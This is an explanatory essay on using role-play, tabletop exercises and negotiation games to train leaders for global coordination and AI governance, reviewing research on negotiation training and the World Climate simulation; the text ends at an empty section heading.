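# Role-play and negotiation games as training for leaders in global coordination and AI governance

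## What are these games, and how is one run?

In a role-play simulation, people act for assigned parties, each with its own goals and often its own secret information. The parties may be a ministry and a company negotiating a contract, or several governments in an international crisis. Business schools, schools of government, armed forces and research institutes all run them, and similar exercises go by other names.

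These games are related to military wargames, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces to Prussia in the 1820s. An officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for representing battlefield manoeuvres and called the result Kriegsspiel, literally "wargame". The chief of the Prussian General Staff saw it in 1824 and introduced it to the army, and other countries copied it.

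These games share several features, though the boundaries between types are harder to define. *A focus on gaming for research*, a leaflet from RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, defines a game as having several independent decision-makers who compete to reach goals. Their situation changes as they interact, rules govern what they do, and the results have no direct effect on the real world. That last feature is a large part of the appeal for training, because a minister can make mistakes in a classroom negotiation without damaging a real one.

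### Three kinds of game

The negotiation role-play is the easiest of these games to picture. *How immersive role-plays and simulations prepare leaders for real-world challenges*, by Oenone Kubie, a case writer at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes one called "Mining royalties in Nafasia". Students work in pairs, with one playing the minister of mines and the other the mining company's representative. Each receives a confidential brief that sets out their party's motives, goals and red lines (the terms it will not accept). The exercise consists entirely of bargaining, in which the two have to agree on a royalty rate, the share of the mine's earnings that goes to the state.

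A tabletop exercise is a discussion, led by a facilitator, in which players take roles and respond to an unfolding scenario. FEMA's course page *Types of Training and Exercises* describes an informal, stress-free talk through an emergency, with very little simulation and no time pressure, in which participants test their existing plans. The California Hospital Association describes the players as an organisation's own key personnel, so they are normally on the same side. They may disagree sharply about what to do, but nobody has given them opposing instructions, and they practise deliberation. The Day After exercises that RAND developed in the 1990s are tabletop exercises.

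In a wargame, the players' decisions change what happens next, and usually an opponent is making decisions too. The subject is conflict or competition, which need not be military; companies play wargames about their rivals. Some wargames involve no bargaining. In the classic Kriegsspiel, the two sides and the umpires sit at three separate tables, and each side learns only what the umpires think it would know. Other wargames allow plenty of bargaining. In a matrix game, as the UK Ministry of Defence describes it, a player proposes an action and gives several reasons why it would succeed, the others argue against it, and a short discussion leads to a ruling. Players may negotiate whatever they like between moves.

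Practitioners do not use these labels consistently. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) call their own game, Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, although in it rival states and technology companies race to build advanced AI. The label is therefore a poor guide to what players will practise. A game meant to teach bargaining needs a negotiating counterpart who has different instructions and can refuse a deal.

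### From briefing to debrief

*Getting the Most from Classroom Simulations* (Timothy Wedig, 2010) draws on more than a decade of designing and running such exercises and divides the work into preparation, play and debriefing.

To prepare, everyone reads a common scenario, and then each player or team reads a private role sheet. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, says the sheet usually lists objectives, capabilities and red lines. The capabilities set what each role can and cannot do, much as a rulebook does in a board game. Players then need time to get into character, which can be hard in a class of friends, where Wedig reports "outbreaks of silliness".

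In the royalty exercise, the pair talks until they reach a deal or run out of time. Bigger games need turns. In each turn, the teams confer and choose their actions, the facilitator announces the results, and the teams face a new situation. A turn can represent a few minutes or several years. The facilitator may also introduce news during the game, as the Blavatnik School does in a day-and-a-half simulation of a crisis over North Korea. The UK Ministry of Defence insists that game time must pass, because otherwise players don't have to deal with the consequences of their decisions.

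Adjudication means deciding the result of a team's action before the next turn. If one team orders a cyberattack, for example, someone has to determine whether it works and whether the victim finds out who did it. Crisis games depend on this step, but a two-party negotiation hardly needs it, since the agreement is the result.

The last step is the debrief, a guided discussion in which players work out what happened and what it teaches. Kubie holds that every role-play requires one. Players can now discuss their motives and strategies openly, and the minister may discover that the company would have paid more. Wedig wants the debrief of a face-to-face game held immediately, because the game leaves no record unless somebody takes notes, whereas an online game leaves an archive of messages to work from. Bartels warns that an instructor cannot check everything players tell each other when many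 are talking at once, and that play can deeply reinforce wrong lessons, so someone has to correct these in the debrief before the players go home.

The time these games require varies widely. In the shortest format, participants answer questions about a written prompt and explain their reasoning, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say takes one to two hours. A full-scale wargame can run for more than a week and take a year or longer to plan.

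### What the designer has to choose

Designers first decide how freely players can choose their moves. The classroom "mini-game" gives them the least freedom. Bartels gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray them. A mini-game may involve only one decision, and it takes ten to fifteen minutes. Because the teacher has fixed every option, students learn roughly what the teacher intended and little else. Open moves let experienced players use what they know and teach one another. But a confident player who is wrong can mislead the others, so Bartels thinks open role-plays may suit novices less well.

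Games also differ in what they let players see. During the Second World War, the Royal Navy trained convoy escort officers in a game where they viewed the play only through a restrictive screen and could not see the submarines' tracks. Political games can hide intentions as well as positions. In the version of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, all teams commit to their actions for a turn before learning what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves the actions together. Secret moves let a team sign an agreement and break it in the same turn. Public moves are easier to follow and to discuss afterwards, but they remove much of the suspicion.

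Results can come from rules, from dice or from somebody's judgement. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four methods:

- In free adjudication, the adjudicators decide from their own professional experience.
- In rigid adjudication, predetermined rules and data decide, often with dice or another source of chance.
- In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result that the adjudicator may change or overrule.
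- In consensual adjudication, players and adjudicators settle the outcome by collective opinion.

Free adjudication can handle moves that no rulebook foresaw, which is a serious advantage in diplomacy, where players keep inventing new ones. However, the facilitator's beliefs about the world then shape what happens in the game. The Ministry worries about adjudicators becoming a "dominant player", and one remedy is to give the job to a separate group with no other role, known as a white cell. Dice make players take risk seriously, and the Ministry cautions against an umpire who keeps nudging results towards the average, because that hides how badly a plan could go with a little bad luck.

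The number of sides also affects how a game plays out. With one side, all the resistance has to come from the scenario and the facilitator. With two, each player has a live opponent. With three or more, players can form coalitions, and they spend much of their effort deciding whom to talk to first. In the Blavatnik School's role-play about the FSO Safer, a decaying oil tanker off Yemen, students represent parties from across the Yemeni civil war and must find a common solution before a disaster.

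### The bargaining ideas

The best-known term in negotiation teaching is BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, meaning what a party gets if the talks fail. The term comes from *Getting to Yes*, a bestselling guide by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton. Negotiators can judge any offer by comparing it with their BATNA.

Suppose that in the mining talks a second company would pay the minister a royalty of 6 per cent, and that the first company has another site abroad, which would be exactly as profitable as this mine at a royalty of 10 per cent. The minister should then refuse anything below 6 per cent, and the first company anything above 10. Mary Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching handout, calls such limits reservation points. The distance between them is the bargaining range, or zone of possible agreement. Here it runs from 6 to 10 per cent, and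 any rate within it leaves both parties at least as well off as walking away. If the second company had offered 12 per cent, the minister's minimum would exceed the first company's maximum, making the range negative. They could not then reach a deal, however skilled the negotiators, unless one side's limit moved.

People often misunderstand BATNAs, and Sebenius (2017) describes several common errors in *BATNAs in Negotiation*. Some negotiators think a BATNA means acting alone, when it is often a deal with somebody else. Some treat it as a last resort, when they should assess it, and perhaps improve it, before the talks begin. Others complain that they have no BATNA, which is impossible because something always happens after a "no", however unpleasant. For parties who can't avoid dealing with each other, the best alternative may even be to refuse today's offer and keep talking.

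If the royalty rate is the only issue, every point the minister wins is a point the company loses. Harvard Business School Press' *Negotiation* calls this distributive bargaining and contrasts it with integrative deals, in which the parties share information and create more value before dividing it. Negotiators call the extra value joint gains. Suppose the two sides must also settle how many local workers the mine will hire and when it will open. Getting its way completely is worth 70 points to the ministry on hiring and 30 on the opening date. For the company, the values are reversed. If they split both issues down the middle, each scores 50. If the ministry gets its way on hiring and the company on the date, each scores 70, because each gives up only the issue it values less. To find that trade, each party has to learn what the other cares about, but players who have just received secret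 instructions tend to guard them.

Such training could help negotiators of the "Manchester Compact", a proposed G20 agreement on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives its core principle, that humans always retain control over AI systems, with guardrails on human oversight, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain wants it signed at a summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), but President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so a negotiator would want to know early what the US government thinks it would get without a deal.

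### Purposes, and four kinds of benefit

People run these games to train players, explore a problem, test a plan or persuade somebody. One game can serve several of these purposes, but designers have long advised against combining them. Francis McHugh, whom the UK Ministry of Defence quotes, wrote in 1966 that a game should aim to give commanders either experience of making decisions or information for making them.

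Bartels's 2020 review of games that inform policy contains the best-known classification of the second group. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise it, there are four types. System exploration games draw out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. Alternative conditions games compare decisions made under different circumstances. Innovation games are used to find options that nobody has yet considered. Evaluation games measure what players do against a set standard. All four types collect data for later use, and the classification does not include games for training or persuasion.

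A single session can be an excellent class and still tell a policymaker almost nothing. The Ministry of Defence warns that wargames do not predict, and that one run can show that an outcome is plausible but never that it is probable. Innovation is even harder to get from a single game. Bartels notes that the American naval games of the 1920s and 1930s, which advocates often cite, produced new tactics because a standing staff ran them repeatedly over many years, changing the set-up as they went.

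A game can persuade people even when it wasn't designed to. The UK Ministry of Defence describes how FMC, an American maker of armoured vehicles, commissioned a game to examine a merger with a division of General Dynamics. The players could not strike a deal and came to see that a different firm would make a better partner, which in effect gave FMC a better BATNA. FMC's head, who had favoured the merger for two years, made them replay the game several times with new assumptions, but the result was the same. When he finally asked why nobody had told him the idea was so dumb, an employee replied, "Because it was your idea, boss". The game seems to have led him to the right conclusion, but a game can persuade people just as vividly of a false one if its designer builds that conclusion into the scenario.

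Someone who reports that a game "worked" could mean any of four things. Players may negotiate better, reaching agreements they would otherwise have missed or getting more out of them. They may know more about a subject, such as mining royalties or the order in which a crisis tends to unfold. Their attitudes may change, so that they trust the other side more or worry more about the problem. Or their organisation may come away with a better plan. Wedig's distinction between learning content and learning process covers knowledge and negotiating skill, and he notes that a single exercise can serve both. But a game can produce one of the four benefits without the others, so each needs to be tested separately.

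Kubie, for instance, reports that Blavatnik students come out of these exercises more open to other perspectives and more willing to reconsider their assumptions. This claim about attitudes rests on what the school's own teachers have noticed. It may well be right, but it would not show that the same students could negotiate a better royalty rate with a real mining company. Showing that would require measuring transfer, the use of something learned in training in a different, real situation, and a questionnaire after the exercise cannot do this. To check the effect on a plan, an official can compare the versions from before and after the exercise to see whether anything changed. Officials may not know whether the new plan is any better until the crisis comes.

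## Does role-play make people better negotiators?

Better negotiating is the easiest of the four benefits to measure, because a designer can assign points to every possible agreement and add them up afterwards. Psychologists have run scored negotiations like this since the 1980s. Their results are encouraging for negotiation courses as a whole, but much less so for role-play, which is only one part of a course.

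### An invented treaty, scored

Suppose two states are negotiating a limit on the training of advanced AI systems. The exercise and its numbers are invented. The states still have to agree on how strict the inspections will be and how long the limit will last. Under their confidential instructions, State A gets 70 points for strict inspections and 30 for a short limit, while State B gets 70 for a long limit and 30 for light inspections. A halfway position on an issue earns each state half its points for that issue. If the talks fail, each state gets 45 points, the value of its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA).

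| Outcome | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 45 | 45 |
| Both issues split down the middle | 50 | 50 |
| Strict inspections, long limit | 70 | 70 |
| Strict inspections, short limit | 100 | 0 |
| Light inspections, long limit | 0 | 100 |
| Light inspections, short limit | 30 | 30 |

A pair that splits both issues will probably be pleased with the result, because each player scored more than they would have without a deal, the outcome looks fair, and neither has seen the other's instructions.

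In the debrief, the facilitator puts every pair's scores on the board, and a player who got 50 for State A sees that another player with the same instructions got 70. The player and the counterpart then swap sheets and work out the points. Moving from the split to strict inspections gives State A 35 more points and State B 15 fewer, while moving to a long limit gives State B 35 more and State A 15 fewer. If they make both moves, each side is 20 points better off.

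State A's player could learn several lessons from this. The useful one is to find out which issue each side cares about more, and to trade on that basis. The player could instead learn that State B cares most about how long the limit lasts, which is true but almost useless, since the next counterpart will be somebody else. Learning to give way on duration would be worse, because next time duration may be what the player's own side needs most. The score is consistent with all three lessons, so the player may well pick the wrong one.

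Finding the trade doesn't settle who gets what. Suppose State A insists on strict inspections and offers a limit only 65 per cent of the way towards the length State B wants. State A then scores 80.5 and State B 45.5. State B might still sign, because this is slightly better for it than no deal. State A's player has beaten the 70 points each player gets from the even trade, but the pair's total has fallen from 140 to 126. Researchers therefore report individual performance (a player's own score) separately from joint performance (the pair's total), and training can raise one without raising the other. The joint score arguably matters more for a treaty that both governments have to keep for years.

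Real classroom exercises look much like this. The Program on Negotiation's *Introductory Negotiation Skills*, a Harvard Law School catalogue page, lists a one-hour game in which a developer and a neighbourhood representative bargain over two scored issues in a plan for new flats.

### What a whole course achieves

The largest set of numbers comes from *Does negotiation training improve negotiators' performance?* (ElShenawy, 2010), which reports six meta-analyses (statistical poolings of results) covering 57 laboratory experiments from 36 studies. The correlation between training and individual performance was 0.22 for short training and 0.76 for long training, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. For joint performance it was 0.37. Squaring the correlations for individual performance gives a rough sense of their size. Short training is associated with about 5 per cent of the variation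 in scores and long training with about 58 per cent, which is very large for any kind of teaching. ElShenawy also compared three lengths of training, and the estimated effect rose from 2.03 after a day to 5.2 after three weeks or more.

An official who can spare only a day should therefore expect to gain much less than a student who takes a full course. But these figures do not show how much of the gain comes from role-play, because ElShenawy counts all the time people spend in a course taught in the standard way. A longer course contains more role-play but also has room for more lectures, reading and feedback, so the correlation applies to the course as a whole. The scores also come from laboratory negotiations, which are much more like classroom exercises than a summit.

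Movius (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Negotiation Training*, asked a wider question. Hal Movius was director of training at the Consensus Building Institute, a body that teaches negotiation, so he had a professional interest in good news, and he found only a modest amount of it. He sorted the research with a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick published in 1959, which has four levels of outcome:

- Reaction is whether participants liked the course and thought it useful.
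- Learning is whether they can show a new skill or new knowledge straight afterwards.
- Behaviour is whether they act differently back at work.
- Impact is whether their organisation gets better results.

Most training programmes measure only participants' reactions, using a rating sheet at the end. These ratings can be badly misleading, as in a case Movius describes. Loewenstein and Thompson (2000) followed a group of executives through a full-day negotiation seminar. The executives were very confident that they had learned new skills, but they did no better in a scored exercise at the end of the day than at the beginning, and 90 per cent of them missed gains they could have negotiated.

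Participants' ratings of a course have some value. Movius cites a meta-analysis of workplace training by George Alliger and colleagues, who found that ratings of a course's usefulness predicted participants' later use of its skills better than ratings of enjoyment did. But ministers' enjoyment of an exercise is very weak evidence of how they will negotiate.

### Role-play as the exam

To isolate the effect of role-play, a researcher would give two groups the same lectures and readings, have only one group role-play, and then compare both in a new negotiation. Such experiments are scarce. Much of the best-known research tests other teaching methods and uses role-play at the end to measure what participants learned.

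In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (2003), Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner set out to teach people about contingent contracts, which are deals whose terms depend on the outcome of an uncertain event. Their example is a city and a company that could not agree on the price of electricity from a new plant. The two sides turned out to have different forecasts for the price of oil, so they tied the electricity price to the oil price and signed. If the states in the invented treaty disagreed about how fast AI will advance, they could similarly agree to lengthen the limit only if AI systems reach a defined level of ability.

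The training took about 20 minutes. Pairs of business students and sales managers read two cases of roughly 225 words each, one about a merchant shipping goods and one about brothers who had inherited a farm. Both cases ended in a contingent contract. Some pairs analysed each case separately, while others had to say what the two had in common. Everyone then negotiated face to face, some in their pairs and some alone, in an exercise that did not resemble either case but allowed for a contingent contract. When the negotiators had compared the cases, 40 per cent of negotiations (24 of 60) produced a contingent contract, compared with 22 per cent (8 of 37) when they had studied the cases separately and 23 per cent (50 of 213) when they had received no training.

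Reading two good cases one after the other therefore gave no benefit on this measure, while one added instruction to compare them nearly doubled the success rate. The difference between comparing the cases and studying them separately fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06), so this experiment can't establish the claim alone. However, *Avoiding Missed Opportunities in Managerial Life* (Thompson, Gentner and Loewenstein, 2000) had already found a nearly threefold difference among management students. Comparers' agreements also had a higher average expected value, at $4.76 million, against $4.28 million after separate study and $4.19 million with no training. Even so, 60 per cent of the comparers' negotiations failed to produce a contingent contract.

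Loewenstein and colleagues explain the failures as a problem of recall. People store an experience by its surface details and recall it when they meet those details again. In an earlier experiment they cite, the proverb "all that glitters is not gold" reminded people of "every cloud has a silver lining" more often than of "don't judge a book by its cover", which is much closer in meaning. If this explanation is right, it should worry game designers. A minister may remember a vivid role-play about a missile crisis during the next missile crisis, but not during a dispute over chip exports where the same trade is available.

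*Open for Learning* (Kim, Thompson and Loewenstein, 2019) is the most useful test of this idea for people who train officials. The researchers tested 420 managers on an executive course, with an average age of 38, a day after the lesson. Each manager in the trained groups read one page that described a case using a contingent contract and plainly stated the principle. Some then answered narrow questions, such as how the negotiator in the case could have done better. Others answered broad ones, such as whether they would use the strategy in their own negotiations. The researchers also had some managers pick a case from the industry they knew best, and others pick one from the industry they knew least.

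The next day the managers negotiated in pairs over the broadcasting rights to a cartoon series. Among pairs trained with broad questions, 42 per cent used a contingent contract, compared with 15 per cent of those trained with narrow questions and 13 per cent of untrained pairs. Among pairs trained on cases from an unfamiliar industry, 38 per cent used one, compared with 21 per cent of those trained on cases from a familiar industry, a rate not reliably better than that of untrained pairs. The most successful combination, an unfamiliar industry with broad questions, led to agreements worth about 30 per cent more than those of untrained managers.

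Kim and colleagues think that a familiar setting makes experienced people defensive, because a new idea about their own industry implies that they have been doing something wrong. Companies nevertheless tend to ask for exercises set in their own industry, and a foreign ministry preparing for AI talks will surely want a game about AI talks. Such a game makes sense for teaching diplomats about AI, but a story about drug companies might be better for teaching them to bargain. However, the experiment used written cases, and role-play may work differently.

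### What people learn by playing and by watching

Janice Nadler, Leigh Thompson and Leaf Van Boven (2003) had all their participants play. As Movius describes the experiment, undergraduates negotiated a salary, received one of four short lessons or none, and then negotiated over a property development, with better individual scores giving them more chances to win cash prizes. The lessons were as follows:

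- One group read a textbook page on how to find joint gains.
- Another saw their counterpart's confidential instructions and points from the salary negotiation.
- A third compared two short stories in which people found a trade.
- A fourth watched a video of actors playing the same salary negotiation and finding every trade in it.

The students who watched the video achieved the highest joint gains, followed by those who compared the stories. Students given the textbook page or the counterpart's instructions did no better than those who received no lesson.

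Every student had already played the first game, so the differences come from what the researchers added to it. The control group, which had no lesson after the role-play, did about as well as the groups given the two least effective lessons. The students who watched the video negotiated best but could not explain what they had learned. They wrote about what had happened in the first negotiation, and the researchers rated none of their answers as even somewhat insightful. A written test would therefore have missed their skill, which Movius compares to riding a bicycle, something people don't learn from a manual.

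Skilled negotiators have visible habits that a novice could copy. Movius also describes research by Neil Rackham and John Carlisle (1978) in England, who compared 49 experts with average negotiators. The experts had a reputation for being effective among both their own side and their counterparts. They spent 20 per cent of their time asking questions, twice as much as the average negotiators, and made half as many counterproposals. The average negotiators made irritating remarks, such as calling their own offer "very reasonable", six times as often. The comparison has some weight because it studied working negotiators, but it cannot show that asking more questions will turn a novice into an expert.

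Playing does seem to teach something on its own. Thompson (1991) found that people reached better joint agreements as they gained experience negotiating over several issues. In Van Boven and Thompson (2003), people who negotiated before being told about the possible settlements came to think about the task much as successful negotiators do. People who received the information without negotiating thought more like those who had failed.

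Practice can also teach the wrong thing. In another of Thompson's experiments, from 1990, people who began with a purely distributive task did worse afterwards in negotiations that offered joint gains. This gives some experimental support to Bartels's worry that play reinforces wrong lessons. It also suggests that courses should order their exercises with care. Oxford's single-issue royalty exercise is a good way to teach reservation points, but a class that went straight from it to a six-issue treaty might keep haggling instead of looking for joint gains.

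### Does the debrief help?

In the debrief of the invented treaty, the players swapped instructions and saw the trade they had missed. Nadler and her colleagues tested a very similar lesson, among others. Students who had seen the other side's points could describe the other side's interests well, but they did no better in the next negotiation than students who had received no lesson. Seeing a missed trade apparently does not teach people to look for trades in later negotiations.

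In another experiment in Movius's review, Yoella Bereby-Meyer, Simone Moran and Esther Unger-Aviram (2004) had 40 teams of three buy and sell in a simulated market, in a series of deals that left room for joint gains. They varied the teams' goals and whether they discussed each deal afterwards. They told some teams to treat the exercise as a chance to learn, to look for errors without blaming anyone, and to spend three minutes after each deal discussing what had happened. They told others to make as much money as possible for their company. Some of these profit-seeking teams also had the discussion period, and some had a three-minute break with no instructions for using it. A last group received no instructions and no break.

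All the teams improved with practice, but those told to learn made the highest profits. The other teams performed similarly, though those told to maximise profit did, if anything, worse than those left to themselves. Discussion therefore helped players who had come to learn but did little for those who had come to win. A facilitator who announces a prize for the best score, or puts the scores on the board next to the players' names, may undermine the debrief before it starts.

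Medicine, education and the armed forces have produced a large literature on debriefing. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, who examined whether debriefs work, found the research fragmented and its theory thin. Kubie's rule that every role-play needs a debrief is probably right, since play without one may entrench bad habits, but it gives little guidance on how to run one. Negotiation experiments suggest that the time is better spent comparing the game with a different case and asking what the two share, or watching a pair who found the trade, than going through the scores.

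### Writing the game instead of playing it

Daniel Druckman and Noam Ebner, who both teach negotiation, have done more than most to test teachers' claims about role-play. In a 2010 chapter, they reviewed research from many fields and concluded that simulations typically fall short of their promise. Their later review, *Games, claims, and new frames* (2013), focused on negotiation teaching and found "only limited advantages over other teaching methods". Across dozens of studies, role-plays motivated students but taught concepts no better than conventional methods.

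Alkon (2024), in a law journal, reads the same work more favorably, citing the 2010 chapter for the finding that students who learn through simulations are more motivated and remember the material for longer. Both readings can be true, because a method can slow forgetting without improving what students understand at the end of the week. Slower forgetting could matter a lot for officials who may train years before they negotiate.

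Druckman and Ebner noticed that in older studies, students who designed simulations seemed to learn more than those who took part in them. They tested this once in Australia and once in Israel. The students heard an hour-long lecture on three concepts: alternatives to a deal, time pressure and negotiating power. The researchers matched the students in pairs and randomly assigned them either to take part in a role-play or to write one. In Australia, another group heard only the lecture.

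The designers understood the concepts better than both the players and the students who had only heard the lecture. They also better understood how the three ideas relate to one another, and they were still ahead a week later. They were at least as motivated as the players, and in Israel more so. Across all the questions, asked immediately and after a week, 86 per cent of the comparisons favoured the designers, and 52 per cent of those differences were statistically significant, which is roughly 45 per cent of all comparisons.

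Designing a game might work because students have to understand where joint gains come from to write the two score sheets for the invented treaty, while many people can play it without learning this. Defenders of playing reply that students need a lot of theory before they can design anything worth playing, and that one design teaches only one lesson. A more serious limit is that Druckman and Ebner measured concept learning, so their result shows that designers know more but not whether they would strike better deals. The students who watched Nadler's video are evidence that knowing the concepts and negotiating well don't always go together. A ministry might reasonably have its analysts write a game for its negotiators to play.

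### "Death of the Role-Play"

Another criticism of role-play is more about how teachers treat students. In May 2008, more than 50 negotiation scholars and trainers met in Rome to rethink how they taught the subject. *Rethinking Negotiation Teaching* (Honeyman, Coben and De Palo, 2009) contains the results, and its thirteenth chapter makes this criticism.

The chapter *Death of the role-play* (Alexander and LeBaron, 2009) grew out of a postgraduate workshop that both authors attended. The organisers asked participants how they liked to learn. Most were enthusiastic about interactive methods, but one student feared role-plays because of what had happened to her in earlier conflict resolution workshops. Alexander and LeBaron compare some role-plays to an ambush in which facilitators lie in wait for students they have set up to fail. They ask whether such secrecy fits the conduct people expect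 of negotiators and mediators.

The invented treaty exercise is open to this criticism. Its designer hid a trade in the instructions, expected most players to miss it, and then displayed their scores to the class. Many people find that a memorable way to learn, but others may mainly remember the embarrassment, and a senior official with a reputation to protect may decline to take part.

Research on confidence suggests that the objection has some force, but that teachers can address it by telling students to treat a negotiation as practice. Cynthia Kay Stevens and Marilyn Gist (1997), whom Movius cites, trained people to negotiate a salary and tested them again six weeks later. Before the second negotiation, they encouraged some trainees to treat it as practice and others to aim for the best possible result. Confident trainees did equally well either way. Those who lacked confidence did significantly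 worse when aiming for the best result, apparently because they avoided thinking about the negotiation and so did not rehearse. When they treated it as practice, they did as well as the confident group.

Critics at the Rome meeting had complained repeatedly that classrooms are artificial, so for the next conference, in Istanbul in 2009, Honeyman, Coben and De Palo sent small teams of scholars into the city's bazaars to study how to teach bargaining more actively (*Venturing Beyond the Classroom*, 2010). Real bargaining removes the artificiality, but a bazaar offers few opportunities to practise arms control negotiation. Teachers also lose the main advantage of a role-play, which is that they can guarantee that a particular problem will arise and then compare how 20 pairs handled it.

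Others wanted better role-plays. Lande (2012), writing about law schools, started from how lawyers actually negotiate and recommended adding multi-stage simulations to the usual single-stage ones. This makes sense for diplomacy too, where a negotiator may spend months preparing and persuading their own government before the final session, which is normally the only part a 90-minute exercise includes. Teachers who defend role-play add that many exercises draw on real cases, and that teachers can grade students' reflections afterwards instead of their scores.

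The two critics, Alexander and LeBaron, never rejected role-play entirely. Their later chapter, *Embodied Conflict Resolution*, tries to revive role-play teaching through dance. Its editors described the original critique as aimed at the "overuse" of role-plays, a milder charge than its title suggests. The dispute has mostly been about fairness, realism and taste. Critics and defenders have both relied largely on their experience as teachers, and there are too few controlled comparisons of role-play with other methods to settle it.

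### From the classroom to real negotiations

The effect of role-play is hard to isolate from that of other training. *Comparing Structured and Unstructured Negotiation Training* (2026), from Rey Juan Carlos University in Spain, describes two cohorts of students who took part in the same business simulation. One cohort also did two negotiation role-plays with one another over Microsoft Teams and attended a seminar on strategy and bias between the two sessions, so any difference between the cohorts could come from the role-plays or the seminar. The researchers presented the design that summer, before results were available.

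Even a clear result from the Spanish study won't settle whether role-play makes people better negotiators. The second cohort received role-plays and a seminar together, so the study can't separate their effects. Its main outcome is also self-efficacy, meaning students' confidence that they can negotiate well. More confident people obtained higher salaries in experiments by Gist, Stevens and Bavetta (1991), but the executives who settled for less than they could have gained were confident too. The study's plan to check whether students who feel competent also score well may be more valuable, though the researchers can do this only for the cohort that did the role-plays.

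Evidence from outside the classroom is much scarcer. Movius searched the literature up to 2008 and described three studies that followed people back to their jobs after negotiation or conflict training. Two of the studies had a control group, and none involved diplomats or ministers.

Peter Coleman and Ying Ying Joanne Lim (2001) gave a 20-hour conflict resolution course, spread over three weekends, to 64 graduate students who also had jobs, and compared them with 42 similar students who did not take it. Four weeks after the first measurement, the trained students felt less negative in conflicts. People who knew them, including supervisors and colleagues, also said that they handled conflicts more constructively. Attitudes changed more than behaviour did. These are good results, but any colleagues who knew about the course may have been inclined to notice an improvement.

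The other controlled study comes from Dell, where Ferdinand Tesoro (1998) compared sales staff who had taken a negotiation class with others who had not. He calculated a 525 per cent return on the class's cost of $699 a person and projected $1.5 million a year in extra revenue. This is the only study Movius could find that measured the business results of negotiation training. Tesoro gives few details about how the class was taught, so it is unclear how much of the projected revenue to credit to role-play.

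Roy Lewicki (2000) reports a less encouraging result from a negotiation course for 40 promising salespeople. The salespeople thought the course had improved their skills considerably, but their trainer and supervisors observed that they could not use those skills effectively with simulated or real customers. Changing their behaviour took six months of intensive follow-up. If people who negotiate for a living need that much support, a single afternoon's exercise is unlikely to change how a head of government bargains.

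Senior officials are missing from the controlled experiments as well. Loewenstein and colleagues used business students and middle managers, Kim and colleagues used managers on an executive course, and Nadler and Druckman and Ebner used students. Senior people might gain less from training, because their habits are older, or more, because they have more experience to connect it to. The experiments also gave both sides the same preparation. Loewenstein and colleagues paired people who had studied the cases in the same way, as did Kim and colleagues. A trained diplomat usually can't control how the other delegation prepares, and a trade is harder to find when only one side is looking for it.

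A foreign ministry that trains a new group of negotiators every year could fill part of this gap cheaply. It could randomly assign half the group to do the role-plays this year and the other half to do them next year, give everyone the same lectures in the meantime, and have senior colleagues rate them all in live negotiations without knowing who had done the role-plays.

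## Do mock treaty talks change how people see a shared problem?

Some role-plays focus on a danger that every party shares more than on who gets the better deal. In these mock treaty talks, players represent countries and have to agree on what to do about a warming climate or a toxic metal. The organisers mainly hope that players will learn more and care more about the problem, and they check this with questionnaires before and after play. They rarely score the agreements, so their results are poor evidence about negotiating skill.

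### A session of World Climate

*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 42,000 people in 77 countries played the negotiation game World Climate between August 2015 and May 2018. A session takes one and a half to three hours. The facilitator plays a senior UN official and divides the players into six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed nations and other developing nations. Each delegation receives a two-page memo on its emissions, public opinion and negotiating goals. The facilitator gives a short talk on climate change, then asks the players to agree on a deal that keeps warming by 2100 well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels.

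Each delegation makes three decisions. It sets the year its fossil fuel emissions stop growing, the year they start to fall and how fast they fall. It decides how much effort to put into protecting and planting forests, and how much to pay into or request from the Green Climate Fund, which the UN set up to help poorer countries. The delegations bargain face to face, and then a delegate from each gives a short speech announcing its pledge and the concessions it wants from the others.

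The facilitator types the pledges into C-ROADS, a simplified computer model of the climate, which shows the resulting temperature in about a second. In the researchers' experience, the first round always misses the target. The pledges are often much like those countries made under the Paris Agreement, and lead to about 3.3°C of warming.

Players tend to be surprised, because many have agreed to let emissions peak and then fall slightly, and they expect carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to fall too. The facilitator explains the mistake by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub. The water keeps rising as long as the tap runs faster than the drain, and emissions are currently about twice what land and oceans remove. If the world emits 10 units a year and nature removes 5, the stock grows by 5 units a year. If emissions fall to 8 and removals stay the same, it still grows by 3. It stops growing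 only when emissions fall to the level of removals. The delegations then see maps of what the rising sea would do to coastal cities and bargain again, sometimes twice, before the debrief.

### What the computer model adds

A delegation told by a facilitator that its treaty has failed may suspect that the facilitator wanted it to fail. C-ROADS gives the same temperature to anyone who enters the same pledges, and its results closely match both the historical record since 1850 and the projections of much larger climate models. Players can also test it more easily than they could question a person, by changing one bloc's pledge to see how much difference it makes, or by changing the assumption about how strongly the planet warms in response to carbon dioxide. In the UK Ministry of Defence's terms, this is rigid adjudication, but players can inspect and alter the rules.

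However, the model only converts emissions into temperatures and other physical effects. It cannot calculate whether a parliament would ratify the deal or whether a government would cheat. The results in World Climate assume that countries keep every pledge the facilitator enters.

Rooney-Varga and colleagues suspect that the model also makes bad news easier to accept. Frightening messages about the climate can provoke denial, but here the players see the results of their own decisions. This is plausible, but their survey can't confirm it because every session used the model. UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* summarises later interviews, in which players said that C-ROADS was important to their understanding and the social side of the game was central to their engagement. A better test would show the model to half the groups and have the facilitator announce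 the same temperatures to the other half without it.

### What changed among the players

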